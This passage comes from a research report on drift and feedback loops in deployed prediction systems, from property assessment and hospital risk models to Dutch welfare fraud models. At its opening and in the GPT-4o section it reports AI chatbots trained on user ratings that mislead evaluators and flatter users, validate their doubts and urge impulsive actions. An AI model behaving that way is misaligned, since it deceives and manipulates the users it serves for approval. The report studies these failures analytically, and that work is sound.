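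The main weakness is that the users were simulated. The researchers acknowledge that one of their settings is unrealistic, and that an experiment with real people would be costly and might be unethical. They argue that the result would hold even if only a small minority of people behaved like the simulated users. They also cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback led models to mislead real evaluators on factual and coding questions. Harmful behaviour also emerged in Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that had made the chatbot excessively flattering.

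### People who learn from a biased system

A feedback loop can also change the judgement of the people who are supposed to correct it. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2025) asked participants whether groups of faces looked more happy or more sad. The participants had a slight bias, and an algorithm trained on their answers had a larger one. New participants who worked with the algorithm became more biased, and the increase was greater than when people interacted with other people. Participants often underestimated the algorithm's influence.

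The experiment involved real people, unlike most of the studies above, but the task was simple and mistakes had no serious consequences. A benefits officer has more information about each case and more reason to be careful, but also more cases and less time. If the result carries over to such work, an agency can't treat its officials' decisions as an independent check on the tool, because the tool may have influenced their standards.

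### From the size of an effect to its frequency

These studies measure the size of an effect under stated conditions. Like the mathematical proofs, they do not show how many deployed systems meet those conditions. In the simplified intensive care calculation, the same feedback loop produces a false positive rate of either 22% or 100%, depending on how often doctors follow the model, and a simulation cannot determine how often they do.

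An organisation can measure it, as the Toronto researchers did when they followed up 100 alerts. A police force could record which crimes its own patrols discovered, and a chatbot's developer could have reviewers check whether highly rated answers were good for the users who liked them. A simulation can use such figures to estimate the risk for one system. Estimating how common the harm is would require measurements from many systems in use.

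## Measured drift in systems in use

Measurements of a system in use can show that its treatment of people has changed, but the cause is harder to establish. The world may have changed, someone may have modified the system, or the system's own decisions may have altered the data. *When Predictions Shape Reality* explains that a model can itself cause either covariate shift or concept drift, so the form of the drift does not identify its cause. Long series of measurements are also scarce. Roy and colleagues note that most audits examine a model at a single point in time.

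### Property tax in Cook County

Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, taxes each home in proportion to the value the county assessor gives it. In *Fairness Drift*, Meng Liu (2026) studied what happened when the assessor changed its valuation method. Until 2018, staff ran a simple linear regression for each township and then adjusted values by hand, without documenting the adjustments. The new system combines many small decision trees and uses much more detailed location data.

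The county reassesses one third of its territory each year and leaves the values in place for three years. The new system therefore reached Chicago in 2021, the northern suburbs in 2022 and the southern suburbs in 2023. This staggered rollout let Liu compare each area with others the assessor was not revaluing at the time.

For every home sold, Liu divided the assessed value by the sale price. Under a fair tax, this ratio would be the same for all homes. The price slope is the change in the natural logarithm of the ratio when the natural logarithm of the price rises by one, roughly the step from a $200,000 home to a $543,000 home. A slope of zero means cheap and expensive homes are assessed alike, and a negative slope means cheaper homes are over-assessed relative to more expensive ones. Chicago's slope in 2020 was −0.43, so the ratio for the $200,000 home was 1.54 times (e^0.43) the ratio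 for the $543,000 home.

The effect of the new system is then

(change in Chicago's slope) − (change in the suburbs' slope over the same quarters).

Comparing slopes instead of average ratios removes the effect of any general rise or fall in assessments, such as the assessor's countywide reductions during the pandemic. The method assumes that the slopes would have moved in parallel without the reform, as they roughly did in the quarters before it.

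Chicago's slope rose by an average of 0.216 over the next two years, which removed about half of the over-assessment of cheaper homes relative to more expensive ones. The $200,000 home's ratio fell from 1.54 to about 1.24 times that of the more expensive home. If this change came entirely from a lower assessment of the cheaper home, its owner would save about $660 a year. Owners of expensive homes appeal more often and more successfully, but the improvement was just as large in the values after appeals.

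The improvement appeared in the first quarter under the new values, whereas a change in the housing market would have built up gradually. It was also much larger than the changes of 0.00 and about 0.05 that followed two earlier reassessments by the same administration with older methods. However, the study covers only three areas. Under Liu's preferred test, the p-value is 0.03 if the analysis also accounts for neighbourhoods' racial composition and 0.08 if it does not. The reform changed the model, the data and the review process at the same time, so Liu cannot say how much each contributed.

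The result for race depends on whether the comparison is limited to homes of the same price. Before the reform, neighbourhoods with more Black and Hispanic residents generally had higher assessment ratios, and afterwards they had lower ones. Among homes of the same price, those neighbourhoods already had lower ratios before the reform, and the new system seems to have narrowed that difference. The evidence for this narrowing is weaker, and similar changes followed reassessments in the suburbs.

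### What the housing market did in the southern suburbs

Property assessments can become fairer or less fair even when nobody changes them. Suppose an assessor values a $100,000 home at $120,000 and a $400,000 home at $360,000, so the ratios of assessed value to market price are 1.2 and 0.9. Over three years, the cheaper home's price rises by 50% and the more expensive one's by 10%. The ratios are now 0.80 and 0.82, so the unfairness has almost disappeared without a new valuation.

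The price slope in the southern suburbs changed similarly. It was −0.46 in 2017, about as bad as Chicago's, and had moved to −0.38 by 2020, while the 2017 values were still in force. To check that this was not just a change in which homes people sold, Liu tracked homes that sold more than once. By 2022, homes in the cheapest fifth of neighbourhoods sold for 2.5 times their 2015 price, compared with 1.4 times in the most expensive fifth.

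The new system introduced in 2023 had no measurable effect on the slope. Liu estimates the effect at 0.007, with a standard error of 0.033. For homes sold that year, the slope was −0.39 with the old values and −0.43 with the new ones.

Part of the explanation is that rising prices had already removed the unfairness between neighbourhoods. Liu measured this with a separate slope that compares neighbourhoods' average ratios and ignores differences among homes in the same neighbourhood. In the southern suburbs this slope rose from −0.23 in 2017 to +0.05 just before the 2023 reassessment, so there was little of it left to correct. The reassessment set new values from scratch, and these gave a slope of −0.08.

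The model had also learned from years in which cheap neighbourhoods gained value fastest, and it set their new values near the level that prices had reached. The boom stalled in 2023, when prices in the cheapest fifth of neighbourhoods rose by 4%, after rises of 24% and 19% in the previous two years, so the model overvalued the neighbourhoods that had been rising fastest. In Chicago, prices in such neighbourhoods kept rising after 2021, and the same method undervalued them, which made the tax less regressive.

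The type of model also appears to matter. Liu built a decision-tree model and a simple regression from the assessor's archived data. The tree model was as accurate as the regression or slightly better from 2019 to 2022, but in 2023 its error was 0.7 percentage points higher. A flexible model may follow recent trends more closely and so lose more accuracy when they end. Both models were reconstructions, so they offer only limited evidence about the county's own model.

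### Why a single audit can mislead

The new system has gone through five reassessments, each with a model trained on newer sales. Liu's estimates for the price slope differ widely. A positive estimate means the new values reduced the over-assessment of cheaper homes relative to more expensive ones.

| Reassessment | Effect on price slope | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Chicago, 2021 | +0.220 | 0.035 |
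| Northern suburbs, 2022 | +0.042 | 0.029 |
| Southern suburbs, 2023 | +0.007 | 0.033 |
| Chicago, 2024 | −0.051 | 0.061 |
| Northern suburbs, 2025 | +0.105 | 0.028 |

The rows cover different comparison areas and periods, so they are not exactly comparable. Even so, an auditor would call the system a success after seeing only Chicago in 2021, but a failure after seeing only the southern suburbs in 2023. The northern suburbs had no clear gain in 2022 because their old values were already fairly accurate, with an average error of 17%, compared with 40% in Chicago.

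A simple before-and-after comparison can get even the direction of a new system's effect wrong. Between 2017 and 2023, the slope between southern neighbourhoods rose from −0.23 to −0.08. The market raised it by 0.25 and the 2020 reassessment, which used older methods, raised it by 0.03. The new system's values then lowered it by 0.13. An auditor with only the 2017 and 2023 figures would credit the new system with an improvement of 0.15.

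An auditor can separate the two by applying the old and new values to the same sales. Any difference between the results comes from the reassessment, and any change from year to year under the old values comes from the market and the mix of homes sold. Liu suggests tracking assessment ratios by price level between reassessments and starting an audit when they diverge. Most legal rules instead tie audits to the calendar or to changes in the system, and Liu has not tested whether a trigger based on ratios works better.

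The study therefore separates drift in the world from a change in the system. It does not measure feedback, which could occur if a higher tax bill lowered what buyers would pay for a home and the next model learned from that lower price. An owner who pays too much owes the same bill whatever the cause, but the cause determines whether a new model would help.

### Surgical risk models over ten years

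Liu credits the term "fairness drift" to Davis and colleagues, although *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* had already defined it. Davis and colleagues used records of 1.7 million operations at US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) hospitals. They trained three models on cases from 2013 to predict death, hospital readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery. They measured the models every three months from 2014 to 2023, comparing women with men and Black patients with White patients.

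The researchers' measures included accuracy, calibration and specificity, which is 1 minus the false positive rate. They ran two versions of each model, leaving one unchanged and recalibrating the other whenever its calibration for the whole population had worsened. They recalibrated the death model twice, the readmission model six times and the pneumonia model four times.

The gaps between women and men in accuracy and specificity widened in all three unchanged models. Recalibration brought the gaps almost back to their original size in the readmission model, slowed their growth in the death model and made no difference to them in the pneumonia model. The pneumonia model's accuracy and specificity also fell more for Black patients than for White patients. Recalibration improved both groups' results but did not close that gap.

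The readmission model became less accurate overall, but the gaps between Black and White patients remained stable. A hospital therefore can't infer fairness drift from a fall in overall accuracy, or rule it out because overall accuracy has recovered.

One likely reason recalibration had uneven effects is that men accounted for about 91% of operations, so a correction chosen for the whole population mostly fits men. In the pneumonia model, recalibration improved calibration more for men than for women, which restored a gap that had been closing.

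Because both versions scored the same patients, the study separates the effect of updating from drift in the world. No doctor saw the predictions, so the results cannot reflect feedback from these models, but they also cannot show how fairness would change once doctors acted on the predictions. Davis and colleagues call the study exploratory. They used a stricter significance threshold of 0.01 but did not correct for the number of trends they tested, and some groups were too small to analyse.

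### A national risk score for veterans

The VA also uses the Care Assessment Needs (CAN) model to estimate which of more than five million patients are likely to die or enter hospital within 90 days. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) used the same formula to recalculate its scores for every December from 2016 to 2020, so any change in performance must come from the patients, their records or their care.

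Among patients with scores in the top tenth, 18.3% died or entered hospital after the first set of scores, compared with 14.3% after the last. By the end of the period the model produced about 18,000 more false positives. Overall accuracy and the AUC hardly changed, so a monitor that tracked only those measures would not have detected the decline.

The yearly figures suggest the model still ranked patients about as well as before. The share of all patients who died or entered hospital fell from 3.76% to 2.97%, while the model still flagged a tenth of all patients by design. In the first year it caught 48% of the cases. If it had caught the same share in the last year, 14.4% of flagged patients would have died or entered hospital, which is almost exactly the actual figure. Removing the inputs that had changed most did not reduce the drift, which fits this explanation.

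The reason deaths and hospital stays fell is less clear. Kolla and colleagues, who measured drift from 2016 to 2018 and from 2019 to 2020, point mainly to the pandemic. But about two-thirds of the fall in the flagged group came between the scores of December 2018 and those of December 2019. The 90 days after the December 2019 scores ended in March 2020, so most of them came before the pandemic disrupted American hospitals. The VA also began using this version of the model in January 2019. If staff used the scores to give high-risk patients more care, the model may have helped prevent some hospital stays.

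The study can't test this because it has no comparable patients whose staff did not have the scores. It holds the system fixed but does not separate drift in the world from feedback. Its main results also don't compare error rates between groups, so they can't show whether the extra false positives affected some groups of veterans more than others.

### When a supplier changes the system

Many organisations use models that another company maintains. Epic, a supplier of hospital record systems, released a sepsis model in 2018 and a replacement in 2022. By August 2025, 731 hospitals used the new version, while more than 100 health care organisations still used the old one. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems.

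The new version performed better everywhere it was tested, with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. But the score at which it detected 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at one health system and 37 at another, even though each had tuned the model on its own patients. A hospital that copied another's alert threshold could therefore miss many cases or receive far too many alerts. Wong and colleagues found no major differences in performance by age, sex, race or ethnicity beyond those explained by how common sepsis was in each group.

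Both versions scored the same patients, which separates the effect of changing the system from the effect of changes in the patients. However, only the new version sent alerts. The researchers counted a case as sepsis only if a doctor had ordered antibiotics and a laboratory culture, and an alert may prompt a doctor to order both. The new version could therefore have helped create the cases that confirmed its predictions. Wong and colleagues reply that the sepsis rate did not change after the switch, and that the old version had also sent alerts earlier. The unchanged rate is only partly reassuring, because the total could stay the same if doctors ordered more tests for flagged patients and fewer for others.

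A supplier can also change a model's inputs without changing the model. *The impact of updated imaging software* examines breast cancer models that use ultrasound measurements of how stiff a lump is. After an update to the imaging software, some models still worked well, but others generalised poorly. A hospital using one that generalised poorly would see drift even though neither its patients nor its model had changed.

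Organisations that use a language model over the internet face both problems, because the company that hosts it may replace one version with another. In an early study of this, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou put the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. By June, GPT-4 had become much worse at telling prime numbers from composite ones, while GPT-3.5 had become better at it. GPT-4 had also become less willing to answer sensitive questions. Those versions are now of historical interest, but the same method works for any hosted model.

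If a test of whether a model can identify prime numbers includes only primes, a model that switches from usually answering "prime" to usually answering "composite" will seem to have lost an ability that it may never have had. For the same reason, an agency checking a model for drift should test it on saved applications from both eligible and ineligible people.

Suppose the agency runs 1,000 saved applications through both versions. The old version flags 100 and the new one flags 150, because the new one adds 70 people and clears 20 whom the old one flagged. If changes in either direction were equally likely, the larger group would rarely exceed 55 of the 90 people whose results changed, so the increase is very unlikely to be due to chance. The agency can learn this in a day, without waiting for outcomes. It should also check how many individual results changed, because if 45 people moved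 in each direction, the total would stay at 100 but 9% of applicants would get a different result.

Hosted models can give different answers to the same question, so the agency should also run each version twice to measure how often its answers differ. A fixed set of questions isolates changes in the system because changes in the world and people's reactions to the system cannot alter the inputs. For the same reason, it cannot detect drift or feedback. The saved cases also gradually become less like current ones.

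### Why field data seldom reveal a feedback loop

None of these studies identifies a feedback loop. Lee and Zrnic (2026) observe in *Partially Performative Prediction* that changes in data rarely come only from the model or only from the outside world. Both kinds of change affect the same records, and if an organisation introduces a system everywhere at once, there is no comparison group to show what would have happened without it.

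Performance over time is also a poor guide to whether a model helps or harms. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows that a model can harm patients and still, after release, do well at separating high-risk from low-risk patients. Successful treatment can make a sound model look worse, so a fall in AUC, which measures this separation, may mean that the model is failing or that it is helping.

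Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, propose a way to correct for this. They first estimate how much the model has changed the overall rate of complications, which they write as CE(M). The share of alerts that would have been correct without any response to the model is then

(observed share of correct alerts) − CE(M) / (share of patients with an alert).

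In the earlier hospital example, a model correctly gave 100 patients a 40% risk of complications, but treatment prevented 20 of the expected 40, so the observed share was 20%. If those 100 are the flagged patients among 1,000, CE(M) is −20/1,000 = −0.02 and the share with an alert is 0.1. The formula gives 0.20 + 0.02/0.1 = 40%, the correct risk.

CE(M) is difficult to find without knowing in advance what treatment prevented. Ansari and colleagues calculate it from the share of patients treated before and after release and the effect of the treatment on those patients. If doctors used to treat 5% of patients and now treat 9%, and the treatment lowers a patient's risk by 50 percentage points, then CE(M) is −0.5 × 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.05 = −0.02.

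Ansari and colleagues tested the method only in simulations, where its estimates came close to the model's true performance. In practice, doctors treat sicker patients more often, so the hospital must account for every factor that affects both treatment and outcome, and it can never fully verify that it has. The method also assumes that the model influences doctors only through its alerts.

### Designs that would identify one

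An organisation can learn more by deliberately varying the system's predictions. In *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024) divide cases into groups and assign each group a prediction chosen independently of the model. They swap the predictions repeatedly, each time after a set number of cases. If a type of case becomes more common whenever it receives a certain prediction, the predictions are probably affecting which cases arrive next, because drift from outside is unlikely to follow the same alternating pattern.

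The method worked well on artificial data, but its false detection rate is a weakness for monitoring. The rate ranged from 0% to 20% in the experiments, although the researchers set their statistical test to a 1% threshold. The method also requires an organisation to make decisions that ignore the merits of a case. A video service might accept that for some recommendations, but a benefits agency could not lawfully refuse people according to a timetable.

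Hospitals could instead withhold a model's output for randomly chosen patients. Those patients' outcomes would show how accurate the model is when doctors don't act on its predictions. Ansari and colleagues raise the ethical concern that doctors may come to rely on the model, and patients without a prediction may then receive worse care. This concern is weaker before a tool becomes standard practice, when nobody yet knows whether it helps.

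Randomly withholding scores from individuals misses feedback loops that work through a whole community or through retraining, as did the daily draws in the Los Angeles policing trial. To detect those loops, an organisation would have to randomise whole offices, hospitals or police districts. The invented benefits agency, for example, could draw lots to decide which half of its offices use the tool. The other offices would calculate scores but hide them from officials, who would select cases as they did before the tool was introduced. Both halves would also investigate a random sample of applicants.

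| Fraud among irregular earners, from random checks | Offices using the tool | Offices with hidden scores |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10% | 10% |
| After a year | 4% | 6% |

Drift alone reduced fraud by four percentage points in the offices with hidden scores. Fraud fell by a further two points in the other offices as an effect of using the tool, perhaps because fraudsters there changed their tactics. The agency could then train one new model on each half's ordinary records and test both on the random samples. If the model from the offices using the tool does worse, the tool's decisions have damaged the training data.

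For such a trial, the agency would need to randomly check about 1,900 irregular earners in each half, or nearly all those it sees in a year, to have an 80% chance of telling 4% from 6% with a 5% false alarm rate. It would need more checks if fraud rates vary between offices. The halves must also stay separate, because a fraudster who learns what the tool looks for in one office can apply at another, which would make the feedback loop look smaller than it is.

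A staggered rollout like Cook County's could serve the same purpose at lower cost, since an organisation that introduces a system in stages already has areas without it for comparison. The organisation would have to choose the order of areas at random, keep each area's records separate, and collect outcomes from random samples before and after each area gets the system. It has to plan this before release, because the comparison is lost once every area has the system.

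## Case reports of rights harms that appeared in use

Measurements like those from Cook County show how large a change was, but seldom who noticed it or what happened to the people affected. Case reports by journalists, regulators and the organisations themselves provide those details, though their writers may have an interest in how the events are presented.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

In 2019 Amsterdam began building Smart Check, a model to select which social assistance applications officials should investigate. Investigators can demand bank records, summon applicants to city hall or visit their homes unannounced, and an investigation can delay payments. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an article MIT Technology Review reported with two partner newsrooms.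 The city wanted to conduct fewer investigations and find real errors in a larger share of them.

In March 2022, the Participation Council, an advisory body of benefit recipients and their representatives, told the city to stop the experiment. It argued that the experiment was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city continued, but dropped some variables that the council had criticised, including age. The final model used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and earlier benefits, but not gender or nationality.

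The developers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, then ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the applications the model flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The city measured disparity by the share of each group's applicants whom the model wrongly flagged. It also applied this measure to its caseworkers, which organisations rarely do before they introduce a model.

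| Selection by | Groups more likely to be wrongly flagged |
|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Women and Dutch nationals |
| First model, past applications | Men (by 14%), people without Dutch nationality (by 30%) and people with a non-Western nationality (almost twice as likely) |
| Reweighted model, past applications | Men, with little difference by nationality |
| Reweighted model, live applications | Women (by 22%) and Dutch nationals |

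To correct the first model, the developers reweighted its training data. They gave past cases that had merited investigation more weight if the applicant had a Western nationality and less if not. They did the reverse for cases that had not merited investigation. On past applications, this removed most of the difference by nationality. In its Dutch Algorithm Register entry, *Researchworthiness*, the city stated that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

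*Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, a technical analysis by partner newsroom Lighthouse Reports, found that full-time parents were already more likely to be wrongly flagged before the correction, and that reweighting widened the gap. Hans de Zwart, who advised the city, had warned that reweighting by nationality might leave migrant women worse off even if it helped migrants as a whole.

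The live pilot ran from April to August 2023 according to the city, or from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports. The model processed nearly 1,600 applications and was biased again, this time in the opposite direction. In November Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible, stopped the pilot because the city could not rule out discrimination. Project staff had wanted another 12 months of testing. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

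Stopping early limited the number of people exposed to the model. It also returned applicants to caseworkers whose selections the city had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. According to the Pulitzer Center article, the city had promised to study human bias but postponed the study several times.

### Why the bias may have reversed

Accounts of the pilot disagree. The city's description of the project on openresearch.amsterdam says that the model seemed to do better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, and it calls the bias analysis inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports found that investigations increased and the share that were justified hardly improved. Lighthouse relied on summary figures that the city calculated, and the city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results.

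One known fault was that the cut-off score was too low. The model flagged too many people because more than half of its training cases had merited investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of applicants. A higher cut-off would have reduced the number of wrong flags, but this fault does not explain why the wrong flags fell on different groups.

The city's measure can also change when the model's false positive rates stay the same, because it equals the false positive rate multiplied by the share of the group who need no investigation. That share, calculated from Lighthouse Reports' figures for the first model, is 40% for non-Dutch applicants and 53% for Dutch applicants. Suppose that reweighting brought both groups to 15% wrongly flagged, with false positive rates of 37.5% for non-Dutch applicants and 28.3% for Dutch applicants. If 90% of live applicants in each group needed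 no investigation, the model would wrongly flag 34% of non-Dutch and 25% of Dutch applicants. This large gap would disadvantage non-Dutch applicants, so this effect alone cannot explain what happened in Amsterdam.

Chance may have contributed. Suppose that half of 1,600 applicants were women, and that the model wrongly flagged 15% of men and 18.3% of women, a relative difference of 22%. A model that wrongly flagged both groups at the same underlying rate would produce a gap at least that large in about one pilot in 13. If the shares were 30% and 36.6%, the same relative difference, it would do so in about one in 200.

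The recorded bias may also have depended on who judged the flags. Officials decided which applications merited investigation, and the city acknowledged that the labels in its training data were open to interpretation. If officials in the pilot cleared flagged women more readily than the earlier experts had, the recorded bias would shift even if the model flagged the same people. Feedback through retraining is an unlikely cause, since the pilot lasted only months and no account mentions retraining.

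The pilot showed that a careful test on past applications failed to predict how the model would perform on live ones. It did not prove unlawful discrimination, or even drift. The city could calculate its measure despite selective labels, because the measure requires outcomes only for flagged applicants.

### The Dutch childcare benefits model

Amsterdam had in mind a national scandal in which the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud over six years. A model helped choose whom officials checked. Most of the accused parents were migrants or children of migrants. The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

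The tax authority's benefits department used this model for childcare and rent benefits from April 2013 to November 2019. Each month the model scored every new application or change from 0 to 1, based on a few dozen indicators. Officials checked the highest-scoring cases by hand, while the department withheld the payment or requested increase, sometimes for several months. From 2014 to 2019, officials checked about 79,000 people the model had selected, according to the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2022), a letter to parliament.

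According to an earlier letter, the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), the model's first training examples of correct and incorrect applications came mainly from past manual checks. The department later added the results of checks that the model had triggered, creating what Pagan and colleagues classify as an ML model feedback loop.

Some of those results were wrong. Officials could wrongly reduce a parent's benefit if the parent did not send a requested document or the department failed to register it properly. The case might then enter the data as an incorrect application and raise the scores of similar parents.

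Harsh rules could have a similar effect without any clerical mistake. Until the end of 2019, officials could stop and reclaim a family's childcare benefit because the parents had left a small part of their contribution unpaid. Checks found errors more often among parents with a small contribution, so the model weighted this indicator heavily. People on low incomes receive the highest benefits, so the model sent more checks to families with the most to lose from a minor error.

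However, the feedback loop doesn't seem to have made the model rely more and more on nationality. The department also trained the model on randomly selected applications, and the ministry reports that the nationality indicator's weight fell as the model received more examples of correct applications from people without Dutch nationality. The department removed the indicator from the childcare model in October 2018 and from the rent model after April 2019. Nobody documented the model's training before March 2016, so outsiders cannot check the early years. Another indicator, the age of a person's citizen service number, reflected how long they had been in the Netherlands, and the ministry did not point out its link with nationality until 2022.

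### Six years without a check on who was selected

The deputy national ombudsman questioned the nationality indicator in 2013, the model's first year, and concluded after an explanation that the rules were not discriminatory in design but could be in practice.

The Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) received a tip-off in April 2017 and described its investigation in *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*. In July 2017, the tax authority told the regulator that it did not use nationality to select applicants for extra checks. Almost two years later, the director of the benefits department admitted that the tax authority's answers had been incorrect or incomplete.

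Meanwhile, the department evaluated the model's technical operation and what the checks yielded. The Ministerie van Financiën acknowledges that the department did not examine the model's output as a whole until late 2019, when it did so for an advisory committee. The committee's figures showed that people without Dutch nationality, single parents and families with incomes below €20,000 were overrepresented among the 1,000 highest childcare scores, relative to their share of applicants. This went undetected for more than six years, although the department could have compared the selected applicants with all applicants in any month, without waiting for outcomes.

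The department stopped using the model in November 2019 because it needed the staff to handle objections and complaints. It retired the model in July 2020 because the model did not comply with data protection law. That month the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens ruled that the nationality indicator was unlawful because a less intrusive method was available, and discriminatory because the difference in treatment had no objective justification. It later fined the finance minister €2.75 million for this and other unlawful processing of nationality data. Unlike the Amsterdam pilot, this case includes an official finding that a model interfered with people's rights.

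### How much of the harm came from the model

How much of the harm the model caused is still disputed. Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) argues that racial profiling was built into the system and that tens of thousands of people were falsely accused as a result. But Amnesty International's *Veelgestelde vragen over het rapport Xenofobe Machines* (2021), an FAQ on the same research, calls the model a small but important part of the scandal.

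Much of the harm had other causes. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens notes that the benefits department began turning towards fraud control in 2011, two years before the model. Officials also used nationality in separate investigations of organised fraud. *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), the Tweede Kamer's parliamentary inquiry report, lists wrong choices in making and applying laws first among its conclusions. If the law had allowed officials to correct a small error with a small repayment, a parent whom the model selected might have lost nothing.

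The ministry adds that nationality alone could never lead to selection, and that demographics partly explain who was over-represented. Both claims may be true, but they don't excuse the indicator, because if two applicants differ only in nationality, a few extra points can still move one above the cut-off.

Early accounts understated how widely the model was used. The Dutch Ministry of Finance told parliament in December 2021 that the department's organised-fraud investigations did not use it. The ministry corrected this in April 2022, because staff had added risk scores to the assessments of a team that helped start such investigations. A high score could therefore harm people through uses other than the monthly checks.

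The random checks offer a better way to measure what the model added than the totals of 79,000 people checked and 35,000 wrongly accused. Those totals cover different benefits and periods, and officials could accuse a parent without the model's involvement. If officials handled the randomly selected cases under the same rules as the others, the results would show how often a check harmed an innocent family, regardless of how the department had selected that family. The difference in who was checked would then measure what the model added.

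### OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update

OpenAI took days to notice a harmful change in ChatGPT. An update to the GPT-4o model, released on 24 and 25 April 2025, made the chatbot markedly more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By 27 April, staff had recognised the problem and changed the model's general instructions. They began restoring the previous version the next day and finished about 24 hours later.

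OpenAI trains its models to produce answers that score well on several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

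Two changes to a reward can together favor a flattering answer even when neither does so alone. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval counts for 20% of the total reward, the honest answer wins by 0.74 to 0.66. Now suppose two changes each raise approval's share by ten percentage points. With either change alone, the honest answer still wins, by 0.71 to 0.69. With both, approval counts for 40% and the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68, a reversal that a developer who tests each change separately will miss.

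OpenAI's other tests also failed to detect it. Results from its offline tests, which use fixed sets of questions, were generally good, but none of the tests that could have blocked the release measured sycophancy. A small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. That trial relied partly on the same kind of ratings that the training had rewarded, so it was poorly suited to detecting answers that pleased users without helping them. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the model because of the positive user results. It later called this the wrong decision.

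*Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement, attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback, and OpenAI promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. In its fuller account, OpenAI committed to adding sycophancy tests to its release process and treating behavioural problems, such as deception or unreliability, as grounds for blocking a release. Testers' judgements could now stop a release even if the quantitative results were good. OpenAI also planned trials with volunteers before some releases and promised to announce even subtle updates.

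This case shows feedback-driven harm to users more clearly than it shows a breach of a legal right. Flattery is not in itself unlawful, and OpenAI described risks to mental health without identifying anyone the update injured. OpenAI was also reporting on its own product, had changed several things at once, and said only that user ratings had probably contributed. Its account is consistent with the controlled experiments on optimising for approval, in which training on ratings produced similar behaviour.

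### How such harms come to light

These cases can show that a mechanism operates outside the laboratory or that oversight failed, but not how common either is, because cases become public for reasons that have little to do with how often similar cases occur.

Amsterdam's case is well documented because the city tested its model thoroughly and released the code and results when journalists asked. Lighthouse Reports had fought for more than a year to get similar material elsewhere. Rotterdam told Lighthouse that it had never run code to test whether its welfare model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately, and the French social security agency CNAF confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias. A count of published cases could therefore make a careful organisation look worse than one that never tests its models.

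As with the British model for benefit advances, the officials who checked Dutch applications did not know why the model had selected a case, so neither they nor the parents could notice a pattern. A replacement that the department tried in 2021 showed officials why it had selected each case, and they passed the reason on to the applicant.

Much of the pressure came from outsiders instead. A tip-off prompted the data protection authority's investigation, and questions from the media led the ministry to discover the wider use of risk scores. Over five years, the government received 19 freedom-of-information requests connected with the childcare benefits affair. Missing records still limited what anyone could learn. The tax authority could not establish whether monthly searches by nationality had been run, because an employee had deleted the queries, citing data protection rules.

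One case can lead investigators to others. In July 2025 the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2025) sent parliament the data protection authority's investigation of a tax risk database and six similar systems. Incident reporting duties may bring more cases to regulators, but organisations can report only the harms they recognise.

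## Tests of safeguards against drift and feedback

An organisation can limit harm from drift and feedback by deciding some cases differently in order to learn from them, updating or withdrawing the model, correcting the model's decisions as it makes them, or having people review those decisions. Researchers have tested most of these safeguards only on past records or in simulations. The main exception is Meta's correction of housing advertisements, which ran on a live service under a court settlement.

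### Exploration in hiring

In hiring, a company learns outcomes only for the applicants it interviews, a problem called selective labels. Exploration means choosing some cases partly to learn from their outcomes.

Li, Raymond and Bergman (2024), in *Hiring as Exploration*, tested this on 88,666 applications to a large US company, which interviewed about 5% of applicants and hired one in ten of those. They compared the recruiters' choices with those of two models. The standard model picked the applicants with the highest predicted chance of being hired. The exploring model added a bonus for uncertainty, which was larger for applicants who differed from those in the records:

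score = predicted chance of hiring + 1.96 × uncertainty.

An applicant with a predicted chance of 25% and an uncertainty of 8 points scores 41%. This applicant ranks above one with a predicted chance of 30% and an uncertainty of 2 points, who scores 34%.

| Selection by | Black or Hispanic share of interviews | Estimated share of interviewees hired |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Standard model | 4.2% | 32% |
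| Exploring model | 24.3% | 27% |

Without data on race, ethnicity or gender, the exploring model's share of Black and Hispanic interviewees fell to 14%, still above the recruiters' share.

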